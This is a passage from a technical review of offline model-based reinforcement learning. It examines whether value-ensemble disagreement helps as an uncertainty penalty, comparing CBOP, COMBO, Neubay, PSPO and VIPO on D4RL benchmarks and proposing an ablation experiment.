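where $a_{BC}$ is the imitated action, $Q_{\text{med}}$ is the ensemble's median and $\sigma_Q$ is its standard deviation. The multiplier $f$ is larger when the recorded episodes have similar returns, which Neggatu and colleagues take as a sign of a narrow log.

Suppose the medians are 110 for the learned action and 100 for the imitated one, and $f$ is 2. If the standard deviation is 8, the left-hand side is 94 and the agent imitates the log. If the value functions had converged to nearly identical estimates, the left-hand side would be close to 110 and the agent would take the learned action, even if 110 were badly wrong. This use of disagreement therefore depends on the value functions still disagreeing when training ends.

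| Log | Imitation alone | TD3-N alone | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah expert | 92.6 | 75.5 | 94.7 |
| Walker2d expert | 108.2 | 26.7 | 105.4 |
| Hopper expert | 110.6 | 5.3 | 37.8 |
| Walker2d medium | 71.8 | 101.3 | 98.2 |
| Antmaze medium, play | 0 | 8.3 | 63.3 |

On the antmaze task, switching did much better than either policy alone, so the agent was not just picking the better policy for the whole episode. On the hopper's expert log, switching reached only about a third of the imitator's score. Neggatu and colleagues attribute this to overconfident value functions, whose estimates agreed too closely outside the log's narrow range of data. This false agreement occurred where the agent most needed to detect that its values were unreliable.

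The comparison shows that the switching rule works, but not how much of its success comes from disagreement. A rule that required the learned action to look better by a fixed margin might do nearly as well. Neggatu and colleagues tested a fixed $f$, which lowered walker2d's expert score to 80.9, but that version still multiplied $f$ by the disagreement.

The switching agent can then continue learning in the real environment. It gradually replaces logged data with new experience and updates only the learned policy and its value functions. As real data arrived, the disagreement fell and the agent imitated less, without any schedule for reducing imitation. New data can remove real ignorance this way, although some of the fall in disagreement may come from the additional training. On one antmaze task, TD3-N's performance collapsed when online learning began, while the switching agent's dropped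 only slightly.

Once an agent can collect data, high disagreement can also be a reason to try an action. ENOTO, a method that Neggatu and colleagues include in their comparison, trains value ensembles cautiously offline and then uses them to encourage exploration online. An algorithm that removed the disagreement during offline training would have less guidance about what to explore. However, Neggatu and colleagues note that adding an ensemble to an already cautious method can worsen its performance before online learning begins.

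### A penalty without an uncertainty estimate

COMBO, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains on rollouts but does not estimate how uncertain they are. According to Jeong and colleagues, its designers objected that well-calibrated model uncertainty is hard to compute. COMBO instead adds a term to the training loss that lowers values at generated state-action pairs relative to logged ones. It extends CQL, whose corresponding term, as Upadhyay gives it, is

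$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

The first average is over the learned policy's actions, and the second is over the logged ones. In COMBO, the first average also includes states from rollouts. The term does not depend on agreement within an ensemble, so COMBO stays conservative even if all the value functions converge to the same estimate. For the same reason, the term does not distinguish a generated state that closely resembles the log from one that resembles nothing in it.

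In Jeong and colleagues' comparison, COMBO averaged 64.1 and CBOP 79.3 over the random, medium, medium-replay and medium-expert logs. The largest difference was on walker2d's medium-replay log, where COMBO scored 56.0 and CBOP 92.7. COMBO did better on halfcheetah's random log, 38.8 to 32.8. COMBO's scores show that an offline method can work moderately well without an uncertainty estimate. The comparison does not isolate the effect of such an estimate, because COMBO trains on rollouts and CBOP uses them only for targets.

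### Keeping several models without penalising their disagreement

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* challenges the penalty more directly by introducing a method called Neubay. Neubay keeps 100 models and draws one for each rollout. Its policy has a memory of the states, actions and rewards so far, so it can learn to try something uncertain and respond to the result.

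The example with S and U shows why memory matters. Suppose the agent will face S ten times, the logged action is worth 6 each time, and U makes S worth either 0 or 9 with equal probability. For simplicity, there is no discounting between visits.

| Policy | Average total over ten visits |
|---|---|
| Always take the logged action | 60 |
| Always go to U | 45 |
| Try U once, then choose the better action | 72 |

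The third policy earns 4.5 on average at the first visit. At each of the other nine visits, it earns either 9 or 6, depending on what it found at the first visit, averaging 7.5. A penalty on uncertain values would rule out the first-visit trial that makes these later earnings possible. Averaging the two models into one would also rule it out, because the agent would then treat 4.5 as the known value and never expect to learn more.

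The paper tests this idea on a choice between two actions. The log covers only one of them, which gives a reward half the time. After training, the models disagree about ten times as much on the other action. An agent with a large enough penalty always takes the logged action, while the agent with memory briefly tries the other one. Trying it loses a little reward when that action is worse and gains much more when it is better.

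On twelve D4RL tasks, Neubay averaged 80.1 and CBOP 79.3. Neubay scored higher on ten of the twelve. The averages are close mainly because of hopper medium, where Neubay scored 54.2 and CBOP 102.6. Neubay's results also varied more between runs. Its standard deviations were 23 on walker2d medium and 28.5 on hopper random, while CBOP's were 0.4 or less.

Neubay still relies on uncertainty. It needs a varied set of models, and reducing the number from 100 to 5 lowered its average from 80.1 to 65.9. It also ends each rollout when model disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the logged data. The paper's definition of conservatism excludes general safeguards against overestimation that come from online learning. The result is therefore evidence that an agent can do without a penalty on model disagreement, but it provides little evidence on whether an agent can discard value disagreement.

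Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, also do without an uncertainty penalty. Their method, PSPO, draws transitions from an ensemble of ten models and controls risk by penalising the policy for moving away from the behaviour policy. It also changes how often it uses each model. If $F(T)$ is the average squared difference between the value function's estimates and the Bellman targets from model $T$, the weight of that model is

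$$P(T) \propto P_0(T)\,e^{-\beta F(T)}$$

where $P_0$ gives every model the same weight. The models' predictions do not change, but the ones that agree best with the current value function produce more of the training data.

Small differences can change these weights greatly. Suppose two models predict different next states from S, and the value function rates those states at 0 and 10. With no reward on the way and a discount factor of 0.9, the models' targets for S are 0 and 9. If the current estimate for S is 5, its squared differences from the targets are 25 and 16. With $\beta = 1$, the value used in PSPO's experiments, the second model gets 99.99% of the weight. If the estimate were 4 and the environment stayed the same, the first model would get 99.99%. Such extreme swings are less likely in real batches, which contain many state-action pairs. PSPO's convergence guarantee covers only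 cases where these squared differences are small.

In practice, the weights had become concentrated by late training, with an effective number of models between 1.7 and 7.5 out of ten on the nine tasks measured. Giving all models equal weight lowered the score on all 18 tasks tested, by 1.7% to 68.1%. This is the best evidence among these methods that removing disagreement without new real data can improve a policy. The weighting may help because some models are poor and a value function trained partly on real rewards helps to identify them. But this cannot work for U, because the log has no information about it.

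PSPO averaged 91.2 on the 18 tasks. The strongest method in its comparison averaged 88.2, as did CBOP, which was not in the comparison but has published scores on the same tasks. Removing the penalty for moving away from the behaviour policy lowered PSPO's scores by 4.7% to 78.6%. PSPO therefore penalises unfamiliar behaviour instead of uncertain values, which also keeps the policy away from many of the states where value functions disagree.

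### Value discrepancies that training reduces on purpose

Some methods deliberately reduce a difference between value estimates, which might seem to support training disagreement away. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VIPO*, compare two estimates of the behaviour policy's value. They learn $V_d$ directly from the log and $V_m$ from transitions that the model generates. The model's training loss then includes the squared difference:

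$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[(V_d(s) - V_m(s))^2\right]$$

This term changes the model but does not push members of a value ensemble towards each other. It also concerns only the behaviour policy, which never goes from S to U in the example. Models A and B therefore give the same $V_m$ at S, so the term cannot favour either model, and all the uncertainty about U remains.

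The extra term lowered the average prediction error on held-out logged data from 0.173 to 0.121. Chen and colleagues then trained policies in the improved models with MOBILE's procedure, which keeps its own uncertainty penalty. These policies averaged 83.6 on twelve D4RL tasks, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* lists this result beside CBOP's 79.3.

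Chen and colleagues also removed increasing amounts of data around 1,000 logged state-action pairs and retrained the models. The uncertainty of VIPO's models at those pairs rose as more data was removed. MOPO's models did not follow this trend, and their uncertainty fell when nearly all the nearby data was gone. The researchers measured uncertainty by the width of the models' predictions, which reflects randomness in the environment as well as lack of data. Even so, the experiment suggests that reducing one discrepancy can make a separate measure of uncertainty more informative.

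*Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021) reduces another kind of disagreement, between a learned model and a value function. Ordinary model-based training adjusts the value function to fit the model. Self-consistency training also lets the value function influence the model, so that together they come closer to satisfying the Bellman equation. The paper conjectures that this makes learning more efficient, and suggests that consistency may be a sensible preference when data are scarce.

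The true model and value function are consistent with each other, but so are many false pairs. Model A is consistent with a value of 0 at S, and model B with a value of 9. An ensemble containing both pairs could satisfy the training objective perfectly while its members still disagree by 9. So neither this method nor VIPO is evidence that the members of a value ensemble should agree about unfamiliar states.

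### The cost of too much caution

The right multiplier for a penalty is hard to know in advance. Jeong and colleagues tried 0.5, 2, 3 and 5 on each task and kept the value that gave the best return in the real simulator.

| Log | Halfcheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Medium-replay | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium-expert | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expert | 5 | 3 | 3 |
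| Full-replay | 2 | 3 | 2 |

A tenfold range suggests that a given standard deviation does not represent the same risk on every task. On walker2d's full-replay log, raising the multiplier from 2 to 3 cut the score from 107.8 to 89.3. On halfcheetah's medium log, raising it from 0.5 to 2 lowered the score only from 74.3 to 72.4.

Testing in the simulator isn't possible in a truly offline problem, so Jeong and colleagues checked whether they could have chosen the multiplier from the log alone. They trained a separate value function for each finished policy and compared the predicted returns. This method picked the best multiplier on four of six tasks, and its ranking of the four multipliers had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the true ranking on all six. Tuning seems manageable on these benchmarks, but the method chose the wrong multiplier on two of the six tasks, including walker2d's full-replay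 log.

CBOP is also less cautious than its multipliers suggest, because combining the horizons shrinks the standard deviation before the multiplier is applied. Jeong and colleagues tested a simpler method that pooled the targets from all horizons and used a low quantile of the pool. When that quantile was more than about half a standard deviation below the mean, the values diverged towards minus infinity. Bootstrapping can therefore amplify excessive caution just as it amplifies overestimation.

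Low estimates do not always produce a poor policy. On the hopper's medium-replay log, CBOP's estimates were on average 172 below the real discounted return and CQL's were 143 below, yet CBOP scored 104.3 and CQL 48.6. A penalty that lowers every action's value by the same amount does not change how the actions rank. A penalty does harm when it lowers the value of a good but rarely logged action below that of a worse, familiar one.

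*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* added a penalty to Neubay and held most other choices fixed to measure any resulting loss in performance. The penalty was proportional to model disagreement divided by its average over the logged data.

| Penalty multiplier | Average on twelve D4RL tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 |
| 1 | 73.1 |
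| 5 | 57.4 |

The average hides large differences between tasks, because a penalty can greatly raise the score on one and greatly lower it on another. With a suitable penalty, the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8 on the hopper's medium log and from 24.5 to 48.2 on its random log, though the best multiplier differed between the two logs. On four antmaze tasks, even the smallest penalty cut the average score from 43.2 to 5.0.

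### The experiment that would isolate value disagreement

None of these comparisons removes only value disagreement. A direct test would copy one converged CBOP agent several times and continue training each copy with the same data and number of updates, varying only the penalty.

The penalty could use $B$ instead of $A + B$, but the horizon weights should continue to use $A + B$ in every copy. CBOP also calculates those weights from the variance, and removing $A$ there would shift almost all the weight to horizon 0.

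Second, removing $A$ makes the penalty smaller, so any drop in performance might only mean that the agent needs a larger penalty. If $A$ is 16 and $B$ is 36 at a single horizon, a multiplier of 3 subtracts 21.6 with both parts and 18 with $B$ alone. Raising the multiplier to 3.6 would restore the original amount. In the full experiment, the adjustment should make the average penalty equal across copies.

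| Copy | Variance used in the penalty |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | $A + B$ |
| Without value disagreement | $B$, with a larger multiplier |
| Shuffled | $B$, plus the $A$ of a randomly chosen transition |

The shuffled copy keeps the overall distribution of value disagreement but assigns it to the wrong states. Its multiplier would also need to be adjusted to match the average penalty. If this copy performed as well as the unchanged copy, the benefit of $A$ would come from adding caution, not from identifying which values are unreliable. If the copy without $A$ also performed as well, CBOP would not need $A$ in its penalty, even if value disagreement persisted.

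The experiment should measure returns in the real simulator and value errors at states outside the log, over several independently trained agents. It should start with the medium logs, because $A$ was usually larger than $B$ there at short horizons. Removing $A$ will probably matter less on the full-replay logs for the hopper and halfcheetah, where it was small. Repeating the experiment without the diversity loss would show whether disagreement is useful when it remains naturally, or only when CBOP's training maintains it.
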